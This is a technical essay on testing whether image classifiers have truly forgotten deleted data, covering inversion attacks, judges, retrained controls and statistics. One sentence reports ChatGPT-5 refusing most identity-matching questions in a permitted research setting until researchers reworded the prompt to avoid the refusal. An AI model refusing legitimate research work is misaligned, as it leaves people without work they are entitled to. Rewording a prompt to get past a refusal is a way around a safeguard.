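FaceScrub has 530 people, so a classifier guessing at random would accept about 0.19% of the strangers. The evaluation classifiers therefore accept these reconstructions because of something specific the attack put into them, not because they are generally lenient.

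Ho and colleagues conclude that many of the pictures contain adversarial features. However, the control photographs show random strangers, whereas a failed reconstruction may have the target person's age, hair and face shape but not quite look like that person. The classifier must assign every picture to one of 530 people, so it may choose the target only because the other 529 look even less similar. A better control would use photographs of strangers whom the target network misclassifies as the target person. If the evaluation classifier labelled most of those photographs as someone else, imperceptible patterns would be the more likely explanation.

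Torp and colleagues report a result that also complicates the adversarial explanation. When they trained a network to rely more on non-robust features, the share of its reconstructions that a standard evaluation classifier accepted fell from 84% to 6.5%. If these features transferred freely between networks, the share should have stayed high.

Either explanation is a problem for a deletion test, because the score counts faces that do not show the deleted person. Ho and colleagues measured how often this happens in 27 attack set-ups, again using the language model's answers as the reference. Their false-positive rate is the percentage of pictures rejected by the language model that the evaluation classifier accepts. It ranged from 14.90%, for a network trained with a defence against inversion, to 99.49%. The table shows five of the set-ups. IF-GMI is related to PPA but also searches the generator's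 intermediate layers.

| Attack, private data and generator's training images | Language model accepts | Evaluation classifier accepts | Share accepted by the evaluation classifier when the language model accepts | Share accepted by the evaluation classifier when the language model rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub, FFHQ | 28.37% | 91.39% | 94.58% | 90.09% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA, CelebA | 73.73% | 98.73% | 98.46% | 99.49% |
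| KEDMI, CelebA, FFHQ | 38.07% | 42.47% | 44.31% | 41.33% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub, artworks | 1.56% | 72.50% | 90.91% | 72.21% |
| PPA, Stanford Dogs, animal photographs | 74.58% | 81.98% | 89.11% | 61.07% |

The worst-looking rate, 99.49% for PLG-MI, distorts the total less than some lower rates do, because the language model rejected only 26% of that attack's pictures. About a quarter of the PLG-MI pictures that the evaluation classifier accepted were false positives, compared with about 71% in the PPA attack on FaceScrub. I think the more serious problem is in the last two columns.

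 In the first three rows they are almost equal, so the evaluation classifier's verdict hardly helps to separate good likenesses from bad ones.

The score can also rank networks wrongly, which matters because a deletion test compares networks. Ho and colleagues attacked two defended versions of one classifier. The first had fine-tuned only its later layers on the private data, and the second lacked some shortcut connections. The evaluation classifier accepted 34% of the reconstructions from the first version and 43% from the second, but the language model reversed the order, accepting 25% from the first and 19% from the second. Ho and colleagues suggest that the first defence gives the target different features from the evaluation classifier, so misleading patterns transfer between them less often. Unlearning also changes a network's features, so the score could fall after unlearning even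 if the reconstructions look as much like the deleted person as before.

Errors also occur in the other direction. Smith and colleagues scored the same saved reconstructions with a standard evaluation classifier and with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training trains a network to withstand small misleading changes to its input, and so to rely on more visible features. Switching from the standard classifier to the adversarially trained one lowered the success rate from 82.3% to 46.3% for an undefended target, but raised it from 43.0% to 90.1% for a target that had itself undergone adversarial training. They treat neither classifier's judgments as the truth and recommend using more than one classifier.

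In a deletion test, an evaluation classifier can recognise the deleted person only if somebody trains it on her photographs, so the tester has to create or keep another network trained on the data the provider was supposed to remove.

### A language model as the judge

Ho and colleagues replace the evaluation classifier with Gemini 2.0, a multimodal language model (one that accepts both images and text). They give it a reconstruction and four real photographs of the target, and ask for a yes or no answer on whether they show the same person, allowing for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. Since Gemini was not trained to sort faces into the private dataset's labels, patterns that cause errors in such classifiers should cause fewer errors in it.

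On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini accepted 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of mismatched ones. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, after which it performed about as well as Gemini. Changing the reference photographs barely affected Gemini's results, but rephrasing the question changed the success rate by about three percentage points. Judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about $21.

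To check Gemini's judgments against people's, Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the pictures people accepted, but also 22.88% of those they rejected. The true error rate may be higher, because the 85 discarded pictures were the ones people found hardest.

An error rate of that size matters when real successes are rare. Suppose it applied to the PPA attack on FaceScrub, where Gemini accepted 28.37% of the pictures. If p is the share that people would accept, then

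0.9516 p + 0.2288 (1 − p) = 0.2837,

which gives p ≈ 0.08. Most of the successes that remained after the correction would then be false as well. The error rate evidently varies between attacks, though, since Gemini accepted only 1.56% of the IF-GMI pictures made with artworks. A tester would have to measure it for her own kind of picture.

In a separate comparison with human judgement, Ho and colleagues report false-positive rates of 15.13% for the language model and 43.70% for the evaluation classifier, so the language model is the better judge. But the classifier's 43.70% is far below many of its rates in the 27 set-ups, where the language model supplied the reference answers. A different mixture of attacks and the language model's own mistakes may each explain part of the gap.

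Other researchers have begun to use this judge. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) reports its verdicts alongside an evaluation classifier and feature distances. Its suitability for deletion tests is less certain. FaceScrub and CelebA show celebrities, whom a large language model may recognize from its own training, and it might do worse with private individuals. Using a commercial model also means sending the deleted person's photographs to another company. The judge compares identities, which suits the deletion of a whole person from a face classifier, but it is unknown whether it could distinguish one writer's handwritten 3 from another's.

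### Scoring a deletion test

Every judge makes mistakes, so the tester needs a procedure that limits them and measures the rest. Before generating anything, she should write down how many searches she will run, how she will choose which picture to keep from each, which judge she will use and what score counts as a match. Otherwise she can choose a threshold that produces the answer she expects. Wen and colleagues allow an attacker to generate extra pictures and keep the best, but only if the selection uses no information about the target data. Graves and colleagues did not meet this condition, because they kept the images that looked most like a 3.

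Human judges should not know which model made a picture. The tester can show pictures from the original, unlearned and retrained models in random order and hide the requested label. A viewer who expects the original model to draw the digit 3 well cannot then favour it.

The tester also needs decoys, which are records of the same kind that were never in the training data. For the writer who withdrew her 3s, these could be 3s by people who never contributed to the collection. Suppose the tester has one deleted 3 and 99 decoys, and finds the best match for each among all her reconstructions. If the network retains nothing specific to the deleted 3, and that 3 is otherwise comparable to the decoys, the deleted 3 has a 1 in 100 chance of having the closest match. The comparison also accounts for the number of reconstructions searched, since 100,000 reconstructions will include a close match for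 almost any 3, whether deleted or decoy.

A shorter line-up is more practical when people are the judges. Each judge sees a reconstruction with one deleted record and nine decoys, and chooses the most similar or answers "none". Over ten such line-ups with different deleted records, someone who guessed every time would have about a 1.3% chance of getting four or more right. The decoys have to match the deleted records in every irrelevant respect. If the deleted photographs all have the same office wall behind them and the decoys don't, a judge could pick out the deleted ones by the wall.

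Finally, the tester should report near-duplicates in the retained data. A photographer may have taken several almost identical pictures within a second, and the person may have asked to delete only one. A reconstruction that matches the deleted picture would match the retained ones about equally well, and the network does not have to forget those. For each deleted record, the report should give the distance to the nearest retained record, using the same measure that decides a match. The provider may have to calculate this distance, because a data owner rarely has access to other people's records. Excluding near-duplicates does not remove every false alarm, even with a perfect judge of resemblance, because a network that never learned from the deleted record or any copy of it can still produce a likeness.

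## False alarms and comparison with a retrained model

Even a perfect judge could only tell the tester that a picture shows the deleted data, not where the content came from. Researchers come close to having such a judge for language models, because a program can compare two passages word for word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers collected passages that a model could complete verbatim. They removed all training text that shared a run of n consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) with any of these passages, then trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed some of the removed passages word for word. A test of forgetting based on such completions would have failed this model even though it had been properly retrained.

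An image test has more ways to go wrong, because the picture also depends on a generator and sometimes on a discriminator.

### Where a faithful picture can come from

A generator trained on photographs of the deleted person can produce that person's face with little help from the classifier. The risk is highest with celebrities, since two public collections of famous faces probably share some people. The tester can use a face recognition network to search the generator's training images for the deleted person, remove any matches and retrain the generator. With digits, the tester can leave the whole class out of the generator's training images, as Chen and colleagues did.

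She can also run the procedure without the classifier, as Wang and colleagues did in one of their experiments with Skyeye. Nothing ties the label to a digit in that case, so if a tenth of the real images are 3s, about a tenth of the pictures requested as "3" should show a 3 over many training runs. If the share is 90% with the classifier, the classifier accounts for the difference. Wang and colleagues show the pictures but don't report how many match the requested digit.

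This check shows whether the classifier contributed, but that contribution may not come from the deleted data. Suppose a classifier retrained without 3s is given a realistic 3. The shape fits none of the nine retained digits well, so their scores may all be low, leaving the unused output for "3" with a larger share of the probability than it would get for a clear 7. A search could therefore find a 3 by elimination, using only what the classifier learned from the other digits.

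In Skyeye, the discriminator may also supply the shape, since it may have trained on real 3s. Four runs would settle this, pairing both the original classifier and a retrained one with a discriminator trained on 3s and with one that wasn't. If the retrained classifier yields a 3 only with the discriminator trained on 3s, the shape came from the discriminator. If the original classifier also yields a 3 only with that discriminator, the test cannot extract the shape from a classifier at all. All four runs need the same loss weights, because too much weight on realism can produce a 3 by itself.

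Some of the content may reflect what the tested network learned from data it is allowed to keep. A network retrained without cars can still recognize trucks, which share wheels and windows with cars. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that earlier tests of class deletion overlooked a weakness because they did not account for how a retrained model behaves. According to *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025), how a retrained model treats the deleted class depends on similarities between classes in the data and is not specific to one architecture.

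Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, mapped such similarities by making a variational autoencoder (VAE) forget the digit 1. A VAE is a generator that learns by compressing images to a short list of numbers and rebuilding them. Theirs used only two numbers per image, so they could plot where each digit lay. The 1s had their longest border with the 8s, and after unlearning, random inputs that used to produce 1s mostly produced 8s, and next most often 3s. A tester can use a map like this to find which retained classes might pass for the deleted one, and then count as evidence of remaining knowledge only features that none of those classes has. For example, if a network has to forget golden retrievers but retain Labradors, a pale dog with hanging ears shouldn't count, but a long coat might, unless another retained breed has one.

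Near-copies of the deleted records may also remain in the retained data. This was one of two explanations for the completions that survived in the language model experiment, where the filter missed copies that matched only in runs shorter than n tokens. Bhattacharjee and colleagues created an extreme case by adding a small white patch to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and giving them all the same wrong label, so that the network learned to output that label whenever the patch appeared. They then deleted a tenth of the altered images and retrained from scratch. The patch still produced the wrong label 94.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% before, because the other altered images were still in the training data. Any test for the patch's effect would have raised a false alarm, since the retrained network was not trained on the deleted images. The tester can check for this by removing near-copies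 from the retained data and retraining again; if the likeness disappears, the copies caused it.

The other explanation for the surviving completions is ordinary generalisation, since some text is easy to predict. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that verbatim completion is especially common for licences and other boilerplate. Such text is predictable but also exists in many copies, so the two explanations can be hard to separate.

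Image networks generalise by combining features. Mandal and Gottwald also made a face generator forget men with dark hair. If that generator were retrained from scratch without these pictures, it would still train on dark-haired women and fair-haired men. If it learned hair colour separately from sex, it could generate a dark-haired man without having trained on a picture of one. For individual records, decoys expose this kind of false alarm. If the reconstructions match the decoys as often as the deleted photographs, generalisation is enough to explain them. For a whole class, the tester needs a network trained without that class for comparison.

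### Counting only the excess

A retrained model is such a network, and it accounts for the other sources too. It learned from the same retained data, with the same similar classes and near-copies, and the tester can use the same generator and discriminator on it. When the test succeeds on a retrained model, the content cannot have come from the network's training on the deleted data. She therefore runs the identical test on several retrained models and counts only the excess,

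excess = success rate on the unlearned model − average success rate on the retrained models.

If the test draws the deleted digit in 70% of runs on the unlearned model and 55% of runs on retrained models, only the difference of 15 percentage points is evidence of incomplete unlearning.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose the same comparison for hidden features. They train a small group of models without the deleted data, each from a different random start. At every layer, they report the group's range and how far the unlearned model's score is from the group's average. They reject zero as the target score because a probe can find a deleted class even in a retrained model if that class resembles the ones the model was trained on. *Source-Free Class Relearning*, which audits unlearned models by relearning, also reports how far an unlearned model's result exceeds that of a matched retrained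 model.

The tester must use the same number of searches, the same rule for choosing pictures and the same judge for the unlearned and retrained models. If she tunes the search on the unlearned model and reuses those settings on the retrained ones, she favours success on the unlearned model, because the best settings differ between networks. The retrained classifier also needs an output for the deleted label, because that is the output the search tries to raise.

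An unlearned model may give the deleted data's label more confidence than a retrained model does simply because its unlearning method handled the output differently. The tester should therefore compare how often the generated images show the deleted data, not how confident the classifiers are. If the judge of those images is imperfect, adversarial images that fool it raise both models' success rates. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels this error only if such images are equally common for both models.

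### What a success is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the retrained models' success rate. The tester starts with the odds that unlearning was incomplete and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio:

odds after a success = odds before × P(success | incomplete) / P(success | complete).

In this invented example, the tester considers complete and incomplete unlearning equally likely, so the prior odds are 1. The test succeeds on an incompletely unlearned model with probability 0.8. If it also succeeds on 60% of retrained models, the ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and a success raises the probability of incomplete unlearning from 0.50 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57. If it succeeds on only 5% of retrained models, the ratio is 16, and a success that could produce exactly the same picture raises the probability to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05) = 0.94.

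The probability that a flagged network has kept traces of deleted data also depends on the starting odds. It is lower if the tester has reason to think that only one provider in ten leaves such traces.

| Share of retrained models on which the test succeeds | Probability after a success, starting from 50% | Probability after a success, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 13% |
| 5% | 94% | 64% |

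Repeating the test on the same network may add little evidence. If the generator draws a 3 because 3s resemble 8s, it will probably do so every time, and the second and third pictures add almost nothing. If the three successes were independent, the ratio of 1.33 would become 1.33³, or about 2.4, which would raise an initial probability of 50% to 70%.

The pictures that Wang and colleagues made after each deletion serve as the control in this comparison, because they come from retrained classifiers. There were no false alarms among the eleven deleted classes, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 24%. At that rate, and with the other invented numbers unchanged, a success would raise an initial probability of 50% to only 77%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester would need 59 retrained models without a single false alarm. With only five such models, the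 rate could still be as high as 45%.

### How many retrained models a comparison needs

Without estimating a false-alarm rate, the tester can give each network a score, such as the share of pictures that show the deleted digit, and see where the unlearned model ranks. Suppose she has k retrained models. If unlearning worked perfectly, the unlearned model is just one more draw from the same distribution, so each of the k + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The p-value, which is the probability of ranking at least this high by chance, is

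p = (1 + number of retrained models that score at least as high) / (k + 1).

With k retrained models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), which occurs when the unlearned model scores higher than all of them. With five retrained models, that minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17. Reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19, and with exactly 19 the unlearned model has to score higher than every one. A tester who also wants to detect unusually low scores needs at least 39.

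Generating more pictures from each network makes each score more precise but doesn't lower this limit, because there are still only k + 1 networks to rank. A tester could instead assume that retrained models' scores follow a normal distribution. This allows p-values below 0.05 with five retrained models, but five scores are too few to check the assumption.

Researchers who want to evaluate an unlearning method, rather than a single network, can apply it to several original models. With three unlearned and five retrained networks, there are 56 possible sets of three that could rank highest. If the three unlearned networks rank highest, p is 1/56, or about 0.018. The three original models must come from separate training runs, because applying the method three times to one model would repeat that model's peculiarities.

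Retrained models can differ widely. In one test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, described below, five retrained MNIST networks scored between 0.47 and 0.71, so a tester who retrained only one could have got a baseline anywhere in that range. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* describes a more stable measurement, the accuracy of an attack based on the classes most similar to the deleted one. This accuracy varied so little that one retrained model was enough for strong results, though most of the experiments used three. A tester has to measure how much her own score varies between retrained models before deciding how many she needs.

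### What changes when researchers add the control

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their unlearned networks with retrained ones in two ways. First, they froze the hidden layers, fitted a new final layer on all the classes and measured its accuracy on the deleted class. Second, they fitted a linear map from the network's last hidden features to the original model's, and measured how well the deleted class could be recognised through this map.

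They did this for the 3s in MNIST and for one class of Fashion-MNIST, using five retrained networks for each. They also fitted new final layers in a larger experiment on making ResNet-18 forget the cats in CIFAR-10. The last column covers seven gradient-based unlearning methods for the first four rows and two for the cats.

| Measurement | Original model | Retrained models: average (range) | Unlearned models |
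|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, new final layer | 0.975 | 0.953 (0.94–0.96) | 0.949–0.985 |
| MNIST, feature map | 0.971 | 0.586 (0.47–0.71) | 0.841–0.971 |
| Fashion-MNIST, new final layer | 0.936 | 0.918 (0.90–0.93) | 0.909–0.951 |
| Fashion-MNIST, feature map | 0.877 | 0.426 (0.27–0.56) | 0.633–0.873 |
| CIFAR-10 cats, new final layer | 0.851 | 0.658 (0.65–0.67) | 0.833–0.876 |

With a new final layer, the unlearned networks in the first row recognise about 97% of the 3s, and the retrained networks, whose hidden layers never learned from a 3, recognise about 95%. The features that distinguish the other nine digits are evidently good enough to recognise 3s too. Without the retrained models for comparison, the 97% would look like strong evidence against a provider's claim to have removed the 3s. Most of the unlearned networks score slightly above the retrained range, but by at most 0.032.

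The feature map separates unlearned networks from retrained ones much better. On MNIST, the lowest score for an unlearned network is 0.841, well above the highest for a retrained one, 0.71. The retrained average of 0.586 is still far from zero, perhaps because the map targets the features of the original model, which was trained on the 3s. The control accounts for this because the retrained networks' features are mapped to the original model's in the same way.

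For the cats, however, a new final layer is enough to tell unlearned networks from retrained ones. Cats are harder to recognise than digits, and features learned from the other nine classes don't fully make up for the lack of cats in the training data. A tester can therefore infer very little about photographs from a baseline measured on MNIST.

None of these measurements uses a generator, but the first row suggests that generator tests on digits could give false alarms. If the hidden features of a retrained network separate 3s from other digits this well, its outputs may carry some of the information a generator needs to produce 3s, and a discriminator that has seen real 3s could supply the rest.

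Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested edits that remove selected directions from the hidden features. On MNIST, the feature map then recovered the 3s with an accuracy of 0.013 to 0.189, far below the range for retrained networks. They call this over-unlearning, because the edit erased more than retraining would have. A tester who subtracts a baseline should report negative values too, since they also show that the network differs from a retrained one.

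Mandal and Gottwald used a retrained control to test image generators directly. Their unlearned VAEs had mostly stopped producing the deleted content, which was the digit 1 for MNIST and male faces for CelebA. They trained each network for 50 steps on 20 examples of the deleted content and did the same with a network that had learned only from the retained data. After this training, they generated 128 pictures from each network and used a classifier to count those that showed the deleted content. Let p be this share for the unlearned network and q for the retrained one, with subscripts for the number of steps. They report

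|p₅₀ − p₀| / |q₅₀ − q₀|,

which is 1 if the deleted content comes back as strongly in both networks.

The ratio was between 0 and 0.315 for six unlearning methods on MNIST, and between 1.329 and 1.529 for four on CelebA. Only the CelebA networks recovered more than the control, a network that had never seen the deleted data. Training on deleted examples teaches any network something about them, so without the control, the test would probably have shown some recovery on both datasets, which would have looked like failed unlearning. Mandal and Gottwald conclude that the CelebA networks still encode male faces and that the MNIST networks had forgotten the 1s.

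The MNIST result is less reassuring than it sounds. The ratio of 0 came from gradient ascent, which raises the network's error on the deleted data and here ruined the generator. Its FID (lower is better) rose from 20.7 to 612, and fifty steps of training were probably too few to repair the generator. The method with a ratio of 0.315 also did severe damage. The four methods that left the pictures intact had ratios of 0.261 to 0.288. These networks resist relearning more than a retrained network does, so they show over-unlearning by the standard of Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

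The CelebA result comes from little data. Each ratio comes from a single run, and the shares are imprecise because they are based on only 128 pictures. If the retrained network had risen from zero to 30% and the unlearned one from zero to 40%, the ratio would be 1.33. But the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be chance. All four ratios are above 1, but they all use the same retrained run as the denominator, so an unluckily low result in that run would have raised them all. With only one retrained network as a control, the rank comparison for any single unlearned network cannot give a p-value below 1/2.

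### If the provider can retrain, why unlearn?

A test that needs nineteen retrained models seems to defeat the purpose of unlearning, because anyone who could afford to train them could release one of them instead of the altered model. Mandal and Gottwald also altered an image generator with 675 million parameters, trained for seven million steps on ImageNet, but they report no retrained control for it because training another from scratch was too expensive.

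The controls measure the test's false alarm rate, so a provider that cannot retrain for every deletion request can still estimate this rate by training a set of small networks once on its kind of data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in about three minutes, so nineteen controls would take about an hour.

The tester can also pool results from different deletions of the same kind. With the AT&T faces, she could train 40 small classifiers, each leaving out a different person, and test each one for the person it left out. If none gave a false alarm, and the 40 results were roughly independent, she could say with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate for people in such a collection was below about 7%. The rate could still be higher for someone whose brother remains in the data.

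A false-alarm rate measured on small networks may not hold for a large one. There is some reason to think it will, because retrained models' behaviour has been found to follow similarities in the data and not one particular architecture. But a larger network may have more general features, which would make it better at representing things it never saw and could raise the false-alarm rate. The tester should measure the rate at several network sizes. If it grows with size, the small-scale figure is too low for the full network.

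A provider can measure false alarms at full scale without retraining. Before training the network, the provider sets aside some randomly chosen records, or leaves out a few people but keeps unused outputs for them. The network has never seen this data, so every successful reconstruction of it is a false alarm. This works best for individual records, because leaving out many whole classes could noticeably change what the network learns.

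*Train Once, Answer All* shows how one expensive training run can serve many experiments. In one experiment, the researchers found 1,000 passages that a language model had memorised and replaced every verbatim occurrence in the training data with other text. They included this change in a training run shared with several other experiments, and checked whether the text inserted for those experiments contained any of the passages. An image provider could similarly train one control network without 1,000 photographs and test for each of them. This would give a good estimate of how often the test falsely reports a photograph for that network. But the 1,000 results would all depend on the same training run, so they could not replace nineteen separately trained networks in a rank comparison.

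The person who requested the deletion usually can't train the control networks, because she doesn't have the other people's data. The same lack of access makes it hard to establish a false-alarm rate for membership inference. If the provider trains the controls, it has an incentive to secretly include the deleted data, which could raise the baseline until the unlearned model showed no excess. An independent auditor should therefore train the controls or supervise their training.

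## Why a failed reconstruction does not show forgetting

If a reconstruction shows nine clear digits and a smudge for the 3, the network may not have forgotten the 3s. The generator may have been too weak to draw a 3, the network may retain knowledge of 3s that its outputs don't show, or the provider may have prepared the network for the check. Wang and colleagues' rule would still count the smudge as successful unlearning. Running the test on retrained models shows how often it reconstructs the deleted data from networks that never learned from it. To interpret a failure, the tester also needs to run it on networks that certainly retain the 3s.

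### A generator that is too weak

A generator can fail to draw a class that the classifier still recognizes well. The tester may have stopped training the generator too early or chosen poor weights for the two terms of the loss. The generator may have collapsed onto a few images, so that every request for a 3 returns the same malformed shape. The generative prior may also lack the deleted kind of image. For example, a generator trained on adults' faces will have trouble drawing a child, whatever the classifier has learned.

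Testing the generator on the retained classes reveals some of these faults but not all, because some classes are harder to draw than others, as Aïvodji and colleagues found with 3s and 9s. Clear pictures of other digits are therefore weak evidence that the generator could have drawn the missing one.

As a positive control, the tester can run the same test on the original model, requesting the same class. If no 3 appears there either, the failure on the unlearned model doesn't show whether it forgot the class. The inversion in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* would fail this control if a person judged its pictures, which were noise even for the original model. A participant in federated learning can run the control by saving a copy of the shared network before she requests the deletion and testing that copy in a separate run.

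The pictures that Wang and colleagues made before each deletion are positive controls of this kind, and all eleven were recognisable. But the test could still miss a fully retained class up to 24% of the time, by the same calculation as for false alarms.

The original model is the easiest case for the test, which may detect full retention every time and still miss partial retention. The tester therefore needs networks known to have partly forgotten the data. She could train some on the nine retained digits plus 1%, 5% or 20% of the 3s (about 60, 300 or 1,200 images) and find the smallest number at which the generator still draws a 3.

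The detection rate determines how much evidence of forgetting a failed reconstruction provides. Suppose the test gives a false alarm on 5% of retrained models, and the tester initially considers complete and incomplete unlearning equally likely. If the test detects 95% of incompletely unlearned networks, a failed reconstruction lowers the probability of incomplete unlearning from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95) = 5%. If it detects only 30%, the probability falls to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95) = 42%, a change that hardly justifies training a generator. The same test could well have a 95% detection rate on original models and a 30% rate on networks that a provider has altered.

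Networks trained on a few 3s are imperfect controls because they learned to use what they know about 3s in their answers. An unlearning method may stop a network from using that knowledge without removing it. The tester should therefore take some controls from real unlearning runs that she stopped early, and make others by changing only the final layer of original models, which leaves everything in their hidden layers intact.

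Unlearning can also ruin the test by damaging the network. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) applied seven unlearning methods to an image classifier. One of them, UNSIR, reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on the retained classes from 98.35% to 27.55%. A generator guided by that network would probably draw every class badly, so the tester could conclude nothing about the deleted one.

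### Deleting the output for "3"

Even an excellent generator can only draw what its guide reveals. Let h(x) be the features in the classifier's last hidden layer. The final layer computes the score for label k as

s_k(x) = v_k · h(x) + b_k,

where v_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant. To delete the output for "3", the provider sets v_3 to zero and b_3 to a hugely negative number. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used −10⁹. Setting both to zero would not be enough, because "3" would still win whenever the other nine scores were negative.

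The image from earlier scores 5 for "3", 3 for "8" and 0 for the other digits. Before the change, the classifier gives "3" a probability of 84%. Afterwards it gives "8" about 72% and never predicts "3". Accuracy on the other digits cannot fall, and may rise, because some digits previously misclassified as 3s may now be labelled correctly. The hidden layers are unchanged. In the MNIST experiment of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a new final layer fitted to these features recognised 97.5% of the 3s, exactly as with the original model.

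Now suppose the tester trains a generator to draw a 3 under this classifier's guidance. The label part of the loss is almost exactly

−ln P(3 | x) = 10⁹ + ln Σ e^{s_k(x)},

where the sum runs over the other nine labels. The weights v_3, which linked the hidden features to the label, no longer appear. The generator can lower this loss only by lowering the other nine scores, so it looks for an image that resembles none of those digits. If the discriminator trained on real 3s, the result could be a 3 by elimination. Otherwise it could be any unfamiliar shape. And if the provider removes the output altogether, the tester has no label to request.

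### Identical outputs, different contents

The nine remaining scores in this example may still carry a trace of the 3s, because the original model learned them with 3s in its training data. Proposition 2 of Bhattacharjee and colleagues removes even that trace. Let g be any network, for instance a retrained model, with hidden features h_g, final weights V and constants b. Let h_f be the features of the original model. A padded network computes both lists of features side by side and gives the old ones a weight of zero:

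g̃(x) = V h_g(x) + 0 · h_f(x) + b = g(x).

The network's outputs equal those of g for every possible image, including noise, so accuracy, a membership attack that queries the network, and a comparison with a retrained model's outputs must each give the same result for the network as for g. Yet its hidden layer contains everything the original model's features contained. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues built such a network for MNIST, its outputs matched the retrained model's exactly. A linear probe (a linear formula fitted to the hidden features) explained 85.7% of the variation between 3s and other digits, compared with 83.7% for the original model.

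Giving the generator gradients doesn't help. If two functions are equal everywhere, so are their derivatives, and therefore

∂g̃/∂x = ∂g/∂x.

Skyeye and PPA's search both use only the classifier's probability and its derivative with respect to each pixel. If the tester starts from the same random numbers, she gets the same pictures from the padded network as from the retrained one, apart from rounding. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 whatever the pictures show, and a larger generator, longer training or more repetitions would not change it.

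A tester who has the network's weights can still find the hidden branch by taking derivatives with respect to them, because the derivative of a score with respect to one of the zero weights is the old feature that this weight multiplies. However, she could simply read the hidden layer instead.

An honest provider has no reason to attach the old network to a new one, and anyone who inspected the result would notice the extra width. The proposition shows that such a network can exist, not that unlearning methods tend to produce one. But ordinary networks can also hold a lot of information that never reaches the outputs. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 passes 512 features to ten outputs, so the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any score. Yong and colleagues use such directions to prove that a network can match a retrained model's outputs on all the training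 data and still have different hidden features.

### Features that still separate the deleted class

Published unlearning methods leave much of the deleted class in the hidden features. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, explain this as a misalignment between the features and the final classifier. Late in training, the features of each class cluster around their mean, the class means spread as far apart as possible, and each label's weights in the final classifier point along its class mean. After unlearning, the deleted label's weights no longer point along its class mean, while the retained labels' weights still do.

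For one type of method, which raises the network's error on the deleted class, they derive the new weights. They assume that the features have fully gathered around their means and that the means stay fixed. If μ₃ is the mean for 3s, the best final weights for that label become

v₃ = −(1 − γ) μ₃, with γ between 0 and 1.

Ten unit-length means that are as far apart as possible have a dot product of −1/9 with one another. A real 3 therefore scores −(1 − γ) for "3", while every other digit scores (1 − γ)/9 for that label. Because real 3s score lowest, a generator rewarded for raising the score moves away from them. In this idealised case, the outputs still carry the information with its sign reversed, so a tester with a good generative prior might recover the digit by searching for images with the lowest score for "3".

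Gao and colleagues also trained only the final layer on wrong labels. This reduced accuracy on one deleted CIFAR-10 class to zero and left accuracy on the other classes at 93.39%. Training the whole network the same way also reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero, with 92.93% on the others. The two networks would therefore score about the same on a test of outputs, even though the first network's hidden layers are unchanged from the original model.

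Like Bhattacharjee and colleagues, they measured what the frozen features retain by fitting a new final layer to them. The table gives the accuracy of this linear probe on images from the deleted classes. The four unlearned models recognised at most 0.32% of these images with their own final layers. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the deleted data. SCRUB moves the network away from the original model's answers on the deleted data and keeps it close to them on the rest. NegGrad+ raises the error on the deleted data while limiting it on the retained data.

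| Model | CIFAR-10, one class deleted | CIFAR-100, one class deleted | CIFAR-100, ten classes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% |
| Random wrong labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that probes recover close to the original accuracy, which is true for wrong labels and SalUn. But comparison with the retrained models qualifies this result considerably. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy is about 15 percentage points higher after wrong labels and SalUn than after retraining, but lower after SCRUB and NegGrad+. When one CIFAR-100 class is deleted, probe accuracy is lower for all four methods than for the retrained models, which score higher than the original. As with the 3s in MNIST, features learned from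 the other classes are enough for a probe to recognise the deleted class. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that unlearning methods could aim to remove more than retraining does, which would be over-unlearning if retraining is the standard.

The white-patch experiment of Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives a cleaner example, because a network learns almost nothing about the patch from images without it. They identified all the altered images and edited the last layer to remove the patch's effect. The patch then produced the wrong label only about 5% of the time, down from 95%. They next fitted a new last layer to the features entering that layer, using data that included the altered images, and the rate returned to 94%. The same procedure gave a rate of about 1% on a network trained without any altered images. The hidden features of the edited network had clearly retained something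 that retraining would have removed.

### Guiding the generator by hidden features

A tester who has the weights could reconnect the hidden features to the generator by freezing the hidden layers, fitting a new final layer to labelled examples and using that layer's probability for "3" in the generator's loss. This would undo the deletion of an output unit, and a competent generator would probably draw the digit.

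Testing for forgetting by fitting a new final layer could give a false alarm on almost every MNIST classifier, because the new layer recognises 3s almost as well on a network retrained without them. The labelled 3s that the tester supplies also teach the new layer what a 3 is. The tester would therefore have to fit a new layer to each retrained control in the same way before comparing the results.

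For a single record x₀, she could instead search for an image with similar features by minimising

‖h(G(w)) − h(x₀)‖².

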